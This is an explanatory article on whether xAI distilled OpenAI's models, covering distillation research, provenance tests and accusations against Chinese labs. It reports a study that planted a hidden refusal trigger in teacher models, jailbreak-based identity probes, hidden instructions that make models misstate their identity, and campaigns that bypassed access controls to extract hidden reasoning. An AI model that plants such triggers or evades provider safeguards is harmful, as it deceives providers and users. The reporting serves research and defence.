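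| Test | R1, the teacher | 32B model distilled from R1 | Same base, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The distilled model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME, and came within ten points of its teacher, R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. DeepSeek trained the distilled model only on text, without using R1's probabilities, so an outsider with access to the same text could use the same method. But the comparison covers only two training runs, and a better reinforcement learning method might have narrowed the gap.

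The costs reported in *DeepSeek-R1* help explain why distillation is tempting. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, an earlier version of the teacher, took 101,000 hours, or $202,000. These figures exclude the base model and the training of the students, and an outsider would pay API prices instead of renting chips. Still, a developer who distils benefits from the teacher's expensive trial and error for roughly the price of having it answer questions. DeepSeek also cautioned that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues noted that a student imitating a proprietary model is roughly limited by what its teacher can do, so distillation is better suited to catching up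 with a leading model than to surpassing it.

Differences in the models, training examples and tests help explain why the 2023 and 2025 results differ. DeepSeek's student models started from much better base models, and their examples included complete reasoning. The tests also differed. A model needs to have encountered a particular fact to know who sang a song, whereas it can apply a method for solving equations to problems it has never seen. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence against distillation, claims that anyone with API access can reproduce a substantial fraction of a leading model's capability for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek's figures make that believable for mathematics and programming, but it is much more doubtful for factual knowledge unless the developer collects data on an enormous scale.

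Students pick up some of a teacher's properties more easily than others, and it matters whether they learn from the teacher's text or its scores. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers secretly trained teachers on a benchmark's questions. The students of those teachers also did better on the benchmark, although they had trained only on unrelated material. But when the researchers planted a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests, students that learned from text picked it up only weakly, while students that learned from scores picked it up much more. A developer who works through an API may therefore get a student that resembles the teacher on tests but differs from it in ways the tests don't measure.

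### When the provider hides the reasoning

DeepSeek's students learned from R1's full reasoning, and companies that sell proprietary models often hide that text or show customers only a summary. Griot and colleagues measured how much it is worth. Their two teachers were Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained students on the teacher's complete reasoning, on a shortened version that another model had written, or on the correct answers alone. These are the results, in per cent, with the Qwen teacher and a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the student's parameters untouched:

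| Student | Full reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.2 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 52.8 | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Removing the reasoning lowered scores by 7 to 14 points. In most of these tests the answer is a single letter or number, so "answers only" provides less information than an API customer gets, since a chatbot normally explains its answers to some extent. The shortened versions of the reasoning averaged a seventh of the original length and recovered between 45% and 84% of the loss. A provider that publishes good summaries of its model's reasoning may therefore give a distiller much of what it wants. However, the summaries in these tests were written to keep the essential steps, so they are probably more useful for distillation than a provider's own would be.

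Shortening the reasoning also made training between two and almost eight times faster, but full reasoning gave the highest accuracy in every comparison.

Reasoning matters in other kinds of work too. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter student trained on records of Google's Gemini 3 Pro carrying out tasks on websites. The student succeeded in 41.5% of test tasks when the records included the teacher's reasoning, and in 33.6% without it. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the rate further, to 31.0%, possibly because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. Giving Gemini a larger thinking allowance did not lengthen its visible reasoning, and a student trained on those records succeeded in only 24.4% of tasks.

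An outsider can try to reconstruct the reasoning that a model doesn't show. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a model to write a plausible line of reasoning from a DeepSeek model's visible response. Student models trained on these reconstructions did better on two mathematics tests than those trained on the responses themselves.

*TraceForge* (2026) did something similar with much newer teachers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It paired the teacher's answers with new reasoning written in the style of the student's own model family. With the same answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, students trained on this reasoning scored about 59% and 60% on two programming tests, while those trained on reasoning from a different generator scored under 4% and 7%. With Fable 5 as the teacher, students trained on the new reasoning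 did slightly better than those trained on the teacher's own. The gap of more than fifty points reflects the damage done by unsuitable reasoning as much as the benefit of suitable reasoning. Either way, hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it.

A study by Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research comes closest to the situation Musk was asked about, because its teacher was a proprietary OpenAI model and the researchers had access only to its text output. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts from real conversations and trained five open-weight students on them. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored the results. Plain fine-tuning raised the score of the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, only from 50.0 to 50.6, while a more elaborate method raised it to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. On one set of unfamiliar prompts, plain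 fine-tuning lowered that student's score from 49.1 to 48.2.

The score doesn't show that the 14-billion-parameter model had become as capable as GPT-5-Chat. It was less than two points behind before any distillation, so the test can't have been measuring much of what separates the two models. The score reflects how highly GPT-4o rated answers to everyday requests, and in 2023 style had misled the automated judge as easily as the human ones.

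In the more elaborate method, after a round of ordinary fine-tuning, Chi and colleagues trained a third model, the discriminator, to distinguish the answers of GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, from the student's. The student then generated its own answers and received a higher reward the more likely the discriminator rated them to be the teacher's. In this second stage, the student no longer had to predict the teacher's words, and OpenAI's text affected its training only through the discriminator's scores.

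### Where validation turns into training

Musk's word "validate" can cover several jobs, and they differ in how much the other model contributes to the one under development.

Benchmarking contributes least to training, since it only compares models' scores on the same test. Most developers publish such comparisons for a new model. DeepSeek, for example, published R1's results next to those of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

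A developer can also use a rival's model to grade its own model's answers. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions to test whether R1 would give harmful answers, and had GPT-4o label each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. People checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o's labels more than 95% of the time. This is still validation, because the grading measured R1's behaviour without changing the model.

Whether grading counts as validation is less clear when a developer acts on the grades. Chi and colleagues saved a copy of each student every 50 steps in a run of about 2,400, and picked the copy with the highest score from GPT-4o, provided its answers were not too long. An OpenAI model's scores therefore helped determine which parameters they ended up with. But a choice among 48 copies conveys less information than six yes-or-no answers, which is too little to transfer a skill, so it still makes sense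 to call this validation.

A developer can also use a rival's model to filter training data, for example by having it select which of a million candidate examples are good enough to train on. Although the rival's model wrote none of the examples, up to a million of its judgments then shape what the student model learns. Gudibande and colleagues noted that by 2023 large language models were already commonly used to find mislabelled examples and help human annotators.

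One model's judgments can serve as a reward signal for training another. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. It used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which then scored R1's answers during reinforcement learning. Another company could use a rival's model as the judge without changing anything else. Its own model would then learn the standards the rival's model uses to judge answers, even if it was never trained on any text the rival's model wrote.

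The most defensible way to distinguish training from validation is by whether the outputs of another company's model enter the calculation that adjusts the student's parameters. If they do, whether as text to predict, as a decision on which text to use or as a reward, the developer is training on those outputs. If they only inform people who then decide what to do, the developer is using them for validation. For example, a benchmark result may persuade engineers to add more mathematics to the next training run, but they still have to find that mathematics themselves.

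A company could truthfully say that it collected a rival model's answers for validation and still have trained on them later. The prompts and good responses gathered for a comparison are also what fine-tuning requires, and the API requests would have been the same in either case.

### Musk's definition

Musk defined distillation as using one AI model to train another. The definition WIRED printed beside the exchange is narrower and closer to a textbook's. It also requires the second model to be smaller than the first and to mimic it.

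The research supports him on size. The student is usually smaller because the aim is usually to save money, but the method doesn't require it. According to *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020), a student as large as its teacher can match or even outperform it. The looser usage is also almost as old as the term. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as Hinton and colleagues' paper, uses the word for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and remarks that Hinton and colleagues meant only compression. A company in xAI's position would want OpenAI's abilities in its own model whether that model was smaller or larger.

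The omission of imitation from Musk's definition matters more. A student model that learns from a rival model's judgments of its answers easily fits the definition, though it copies no text. Using a model to filter training data also fits, though a little less clearly. Read literally, the definition even covers an AI agent that writes the software for another model's training run, which few people would call distillation. A better definition would add that the student trains on the other model's outputs and gains some of that model's abilities as a result.

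Musk's description was still reasonable for an answer given on the witness stand. Engineers now routinely use "distillation" for fine-tuning on a teacher's text, even though that text lacks the softened probabilities that defined the method in 2015. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues still preferred to call this "imitation", partly because someone who copies a proprietary model doesn't know how its makers built it. In 2026, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* introduced both training on text and training on probabilities as distillation.

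Musk's definition is broader than WIRED's, which makes his "Partly" less informative. He could have been accepting that xAI fine-tuned its models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, or only that an OpenAI model's judgements supplied a reward at some stage. But even his definition excludes benchmarking and grading. If xAI had only tested its models against OpenAI's, it would not have distilled them by that definition, and the accurate answer to Savitt's question would have been no.

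## What does "partly" establish about Grok?

If Musk's answer is accurate, xAI trained at least one of its models partly on an OpenAI model's output. He didn't establish which version of Grok that was, or how much the output contributed to it. The outside evidence is suggestive at best. In 2023 an early Grok cited OpenAI's policy when it refused a request, and in a later comparison of six models a classifier usually mistook Grok-2's writing for ChatGPT's. Distillation would explain both, but so might ChatGPT text that xAI had scraped from the web.

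### What the answer leaves open

Savitt didn't ask about a particular model, date or amount of data, and Musk didn't specify any. By April 2026 xAI and OpenAI had each released many models, so "Partly" could refer to any Grok from the first one in 2023 to the one on sale during the trial. The OpenAI model could also be an early or a recent one.

Musk also didn't say at what stage of training xAI used OpenAI's output. Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens, largely from the web, then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A few hundred thousand ChatGPT answers would make little difference in pretraining, but the same answers could shape how a chatbot talks and reasons if the developer used them for fine-tuning.

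How xAI obtained the outputs of OpenAI's models is also unknown. It could have sent questions to OpenAI's API, typed them into ChatGPT, or collected conversations that other people had posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did for their 2023 experiments. OpenAI should have had some record of the requests in the first two cases, but in the third it would have had nothing that pointed to xAI.

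No later public statement by Musk or xAI appears to have supplied any of these details.

### Ways to read "partly"

The most natural reading of "partly" is that OpenAI's output made up a small share of the training data. That may well be true, but even a tiny share could make a model visibly resemble OpenAI's. xAI trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The largest set of ChatGPT output that Gudibande and colleagues used, 150 million tokens, would be at most 0.0015% of that, and it was enough to make their much smaller models lay out answers the way ChatGPT did.

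Musk may instead have meant that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to train only some of its own. The record contains no evidence for or against this reading. If it is right, the headline *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* would be true of only some Grok models.

Musk said "Partly" in answer to a question about training, so unless he misspoke, xAI did more than run comparisons. His remark about validation suggests the milder reading that xAI only used OpenAI's models to evaluate its own, and WIRED reports that American labs do use each other's models to test progress and assess safety. His answer about training would also fit a case in which OpenAI's models graded xAI's and xAI used the grades as a reward or a filter.

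Finally, "Partly" may just have been a reluctant yes. This is the most likely explanation, given that Musk had resisted yes-or-no questions the day before, but a reluctant witness could give that answer whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models a little or a lot. Semafor paraphrased the answer as an admission that xAI had done so "to some extent", which is about as much as we can conclude from it.

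### The refusal of December 2023

xAI had faced a version of Savitt's question before. On Friday 8 December 2023, shortly after Grok's wide release, the security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot in which Grok turned down a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy", as Ars Technica reported in *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023). Grok also told a user to report problems to OpenAI's support address, according to the Daily Dot.

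Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, did not dispute the screenshot. He replied the next day that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had "accidentally picked up some of them" while training Grok on a large amount of web data. According to the Daily Dot, he also called the problem "very rare", promised that future versions of Grok would not have it, and said that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok". With the last point he was responding to a suspicion, which The Hindu also reported, that xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase. His denial doesn't address distillation, because a developer can distill a model using its answers, without access to its code.

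Babuschkin's explanation is plausible. According to *Grok AI*, a secondary account by The Pratt Perspective, early Grok was trained on internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and material curated by xAI's "AI Tutors". OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, so by then people had been posting its answers for most of a year. DeepSeek later gave much the same explanation for how OpenAI's text got into its V3 base model.

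A developer who deliberately distils a model picks the questions and filters the answers, while one whose data is contaminated in this way gets whatever people happened to post, scattered through a huge body of other writing. The model learns from the text in the same way in both cases, so its finished behaviour is a poor guide to the developer's intentions. A refusal that names OpenAI counts slightly against careful distillation, because searching the training data for "OpenAI" would have caught such answers, but it doesn't count against careless distillation.

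In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested models for such slips with an identity probe. They asked models questions such as who had developed them and where their makers were based, using jailbreak prompts meant to bypass the models' training. Another model then flagged answers that contradicted the facts. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus had the most flagged answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost none.

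But a developer can train a model to give the right name. By the stricter of Lee and colleagues' scores for this comparison, a raw Qwen model with 7 billion parameters claimed a false identity in about 21% of attempts, and the version fine-tuned for conversation did so in 0.1%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, did not get the highest score. It mostly said that Microsoft had built it, alone or with OpenAI. So a model known to be distilled can do fairly well on the test, and a model can fail it because its training data from the web included too many ChatGPT transcripts. Models also invent answers. When Lee and colleagues asked who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that some models had made up under questioning, Llama, Gemini and GPT all gave an answer.

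More recent models are no more reliable about their own identity. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a current DeepSeek model calls itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that a suitable hidden instruction made every substitute model in the experiment claim to be a different model. Tian wanted to catch resellers who swap one model for another, and judged such self-reports "useless in either direction" for that purpose.

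The 2023 refusal is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT's text had got into Grok's training data, which xAI conceded, but poor evidence of how it got there. Musk probably didn't have this old accident in mind when he said "Partly", though that would be the most innocent reading. He had defined distillation as *using* one model to train another, and his defence was that AI companies generally do it, which people seldom say of an accident.

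### What xAI has disclosed

A company can settle such questions by publishing what it trained on, but xAI has mostly chosen not to. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on openness. In December 2025, its *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company a zero on disclosure of how it crawls the web, noting that xAI had provided no information about how it acquires data.

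Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it makes the company reveal trade secrets and forces it to speak. Hattingh notes in another commentary for the same institute that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released their summaries. A developer's choice of data is commercially valuable whether or not any of it came from a rival, so xAI's reluctance should not be treated as a sign of guilt.

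xAI disclosed more under European law. In its July 2026 summary of Grok 4.5, its first under the EU's AI Act, xAI reported using all six categories of data source in the European Commission's template, according to Maynard in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. One of the six is synthetic data, which means training text written by a model. So xAI acknowledges that it trained Grok 4.5 partly on AI-written text. That isn't an admission that it used text from OpenAI's models, because text written by earlier versions of Grok would belong in the same category.

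xAI entered "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies". That field concerns models made by modifying an existing model. A company that collects ChatGPT's answers doesn't get the parameters it would need to modify ChatGPT, so the entry is not a denial of distillation.

xAI did build Grok 4.6 in that way, starting from Grok 4.5. In its update for the newer model, xAI lists content produced by third parties, data from users and contractors, and "internally generated data", and adds that the extra training used anonymised workflow data from Cursor. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Records of their work could therefore include code that OpenAI's models wrote, unless xAI took it out. This would be a route to training on a rival's output that fits neither a deliberate campaign of questions nor an accidental scrape of the web.

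Both documents date from after Musk's testimony and describe later models. Even a complete list of sources for Grok 4.5 would not show what xAI did for earlier versions.

### Tests of Grok's writing

If the developer won't say, outsiders can still test a model's writing for signs that it derives from another model or was trained on that model's output. The most common of these provenance tests is a style classifier, a program that learns to guess which model wrote a text.

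Sun, Yin and colleagues tested Grok most directly in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of answers it had not seen. Much of the difference was in word choice, since a classifier trained on answers with the words in random order was still right 88.9% of the time. Grok-2 clearly had a distinct style, and the classifier could tell its answers from GPT-4o's nearly every time.

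Sun and colleagues then added Phi-4 and left out one model at a time, so the classifier had to assign the missing model's answers to one of the other five. These were the results when they left out Grok-2.

| Model chosen for Grok-2's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 82.8% |
| Phi-4 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% |

This would be expected if xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, because a model trained on another model's outputs picks up its style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two unrelated base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%).

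But the classifier could not answer "none of these", so the 82.8% shows only that Grok-2 resembled ChatGPT more than it resembled the four alternatives, not how closely. Claude's and Gemini's answers also showed a strong tendency to be classified as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT may have had the most typical chatbot style of the period, either because others copied it or because the web was full of its text.

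The classifier can't detect the direction of influence either. It assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's own answers to Phi-4, although Phi-4 was the student. The prompts also came from dialogues that ChatGPT had generated, which may have pushed every model towards ChatGPT's style. Tian found that models drift towards the style of the conversation they continue. When DeepSeek took over after four turns written by Claude Sonnet, a classifier recognised the change 72% of the time, down from 97%. Those conversations were long, though, and a single prompt probably has a smaller effect.

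*Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025) seems at first to contradict the result for Grok-2. The researchers, who work at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-written text, trained three different classifiers on text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI families. To avoid false accusations, they accepted a verdict only when all three classifiers agreed. On 200,000 test texts from those families, the classifiers disagreed on about 1%, and the false attribution rate was 0.04%.

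They then gave 13,000 prompts to four models that the classifiers had never seen. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI but did not agree on the source of any text by Grok-1.

That result doesn't rule out distillation in Grok, because Phi-4's result was almost the same. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of its texts, so the method missed a model that Lee and colleagues single out as a product of distillation from GPT. In addition, Bitton and colleagues ran Grok-1 on their own machines, and the Grok-1 that xAI released for download was the raw model from the end of pretraining, which hadn't yet learned to answer like a chatbot. It would have lacked any imitation of ChatGPT that xAI added during fine-tuning, along with most of the manner that Grok's users saw in December 2023.

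Lee and colleagues took another approach, having a model score from 1 to 5 how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. They did not include Grok, but their results suggest that such scores would be weak evidence of whether it was distilled. On mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they regard as little distilled, scored 4.11 for similarity to GPT-4o. DeepSeek's small distilled models, which are documented as having been trained on R1's outputs, scored only 3.24 to 3.78 for similarity to R1 on problems from the same collection. Two good models will often solve an equation in the same way without either having learned from the other.

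### Tests that could say more

Both weaknesses, the forced choice and the confusion of likeness with descent, come from a missing baseline. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, supply one. Their method, SCOUT, replaces words with grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb" and counts sequences of three to five labels, so that it captures the build of sentences and ignores their subject. For a suspected student S and a possible teacher T, it computes

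Z(S, T) = (1/σ) · average over prompts of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)]

Here δᵢ(S, T) is the distance between the student's answer to prompt i and the teacher's usual patterns, μᵢ(T) is the average distance of the other candidate teachers from T on that prompt, and σ is the spread of those distances. Suppose the student's average distance from ChatGPT is 0.30, while the other candidates average 0.40 with a spread of 0.05. Then Z is −2, so the student is closer to ChatGPT than the other candidates typically are. If ChatGPT just had the most typical style, the other candidates would also be close to it, and Z would stay near zero. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest Z, but names no teacher if the second-lowest score is too close to the lowest.

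Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had developed further from students of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT traced all twelve to R1 on four sets of prompts. In a separate trial, it identified the teachers of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and it named no teacher when the true one was missing from the list.

SCOUT needs only text, so anyone with access to Grok and its rivals could apply it. A positive result for OpenAI would be better evidence than the 82.8%, but it would not show whether xAI had asked for the text or found it. It might not identify the OpenAI model either, since accuracy drops sharply when the candidates include closely related models. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, because Jang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover. They warn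 that failure to detect a teacher does not establish that the developer never used one.

The most sensitive tests need the teacher's owner to prepare in advance. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) planted a recognisable pattern in a teacher's answers to mathematics questions and trained students on 1,000 of the teacher's answers. When only 50 of those were about mathematics, the student still reproduced the pattern on 57 of 100 test questions, well above the 22 needed for a positive result. When none were about mathematics, the student never reproduced it. A provider can also watermark its model's text with a slight statistical bias in the choice of words, which a student may inherit. In *TextSeal* (2026), watermarked reasoning taught a student about as well as unmarked reasoning, so a distiller would have little reason to notice the mark.

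Methods like these could detect OpenAI's text even if it made up only a small share of the training data, as "partly" suggests. For the Grok models Musk was talking about, however, OpenAI would have had to mark the text before xAI obtained it, and no report of the trial mentions such a mark.

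## Do AI companies generally distil one another's models?

Musk's statement that AI companies generally do this is true of some kinds of distillation but unproven for the kind Savitt asked about. Leading developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own large ones, and developers can freely train on many open-weight models. The contested practice is training on a rival's proprietary model against its terms of use. By December 2026, American companies and agencies had accused at least eight Chinese developers of this, in some cases with detailed evidence. Much less is public about American companies distilling one another's models, and Musk's testimony is among the clearest evidence that they do.

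### Distillation that breaks no rules

The most common kind of distillation is a company distilling its own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading labs "routinely distill their own models" to give customers smaller, cheaper versions. Hinton and colleagues proposed the technique for much the same purpose, and the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers are a well-documented example. If Musk had this practice in mind, he was right about the industry. But Savitt had asked about the models of a competitor, OpenAI.

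A company can also train on the answers of another developer's open-weight model, and many licences allow this. Griot and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as a teacher in this way, and Jang and colleagues traced twelve public models from other groups back to DeepSeek-R1. These cases show that the practice is easy and done openly, but they don't show how much the largest companies rely on it. There is no evidence that Musk's "Partly" referred to training on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which would be a harmless explanation. If it did, he had good reason to say so in court.

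Permission to train on a rival's proprietary model is probably much rarer, because the rival would be giving away its advantage. The best example is Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it presumably had OpenAI's consent to distil GPT. Phi-4 is an example of one American company training on another's model, but it is little evidence of what companies do without permission.

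### OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek

The best-known accusation dates from January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks did not describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give details. Nolan noted that OpenAI might struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data. DeepSeek said in its paper on R1 that its base model had picked up text from OpenAI's models through web pages.

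On 12 February 2026, OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work as it trained the successor to R1. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation", according to a Reuters story in The News.

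Unlike Sacks's remark, the memo ties the activity to people at DeepSeek. But neither news story gives the number of accounts or exchanges, and evidence that employees collected answers doesn't establish which model, if any, DeepSeek trained on them. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Google complained the same month that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

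### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. On 23 February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, it regarded this use as a breach of its rules, whatever its purpose.

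Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence", mainly from internet addresses and the data attached to requests. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The case against MiniMax also rests on timing. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. However, Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account.

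In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, whose Qwen lab makes some of the most widely used open-weight models, of distilling Claude. In a letter to American senators and White House officials, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of accounts at nearly 25,000, while Lawfare puts it slightly above 25,000.

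In September, a longer report from Anthropic, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five. The table compares these with the company's February figures. All the counts are minimums, and each daily average is a September count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
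|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |
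| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | | |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's September figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

These volumes are easily large enough for distillation. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its small models, and by Anthropic's count it exchanged fifteen times that many messages with Claude in two weeks in July. But some exchanges may have served only to answer customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the results for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from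 people who thought they were using its Kimi model.

Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It also had Claude judge other models' answers and filter training data. In the campaign that Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. A company could say, as Musk did, that it was using another AI to "validate" its own, but Anthropic included these uses in its evidence of distillation.

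Such evidence is usually weakest on what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's September report is more specific on this than OpenAI's memo. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It did not fully explain how it knew. However, it also said that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Anthropic may therefore have seen parts of the training process through the coding work these companies gave Claude. In MiniMax's case, by contrast, Anthropic inferred the purpose from a business that MiniMax set up to resell access to American models.

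Anthropic said that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that trains on such records can distil a model without using it directly, so a count of suspicious accounts would miss this kind of distillation.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the risk of inferring distillation from a model's quality. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build K3, researchers replied that there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. On 22 July, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether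 Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was more willing to accuse Moonshot on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which OpenAI first noticed at the start of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest of the activity was related.

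Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. The attribution is plausible because Anthropic separately accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning, but OpenAI's accusation is less well supported than Anthropic's. Kimi K3 was already public when the number of prompts rose sharply, so this campaign can explain little of K3's ability and at most would have helped a later model.

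### How the accused replied

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three developers Anthropic first accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's AI. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies less than three months later.

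The Chinese government has answered more fully. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, five from Anthropic's September list plus the developer StepFun. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral and common practice that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard. After Anthropic's September report, China's Foreign Ministry said it firmly opposed attempts to distort the facts and smear China, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong news service.

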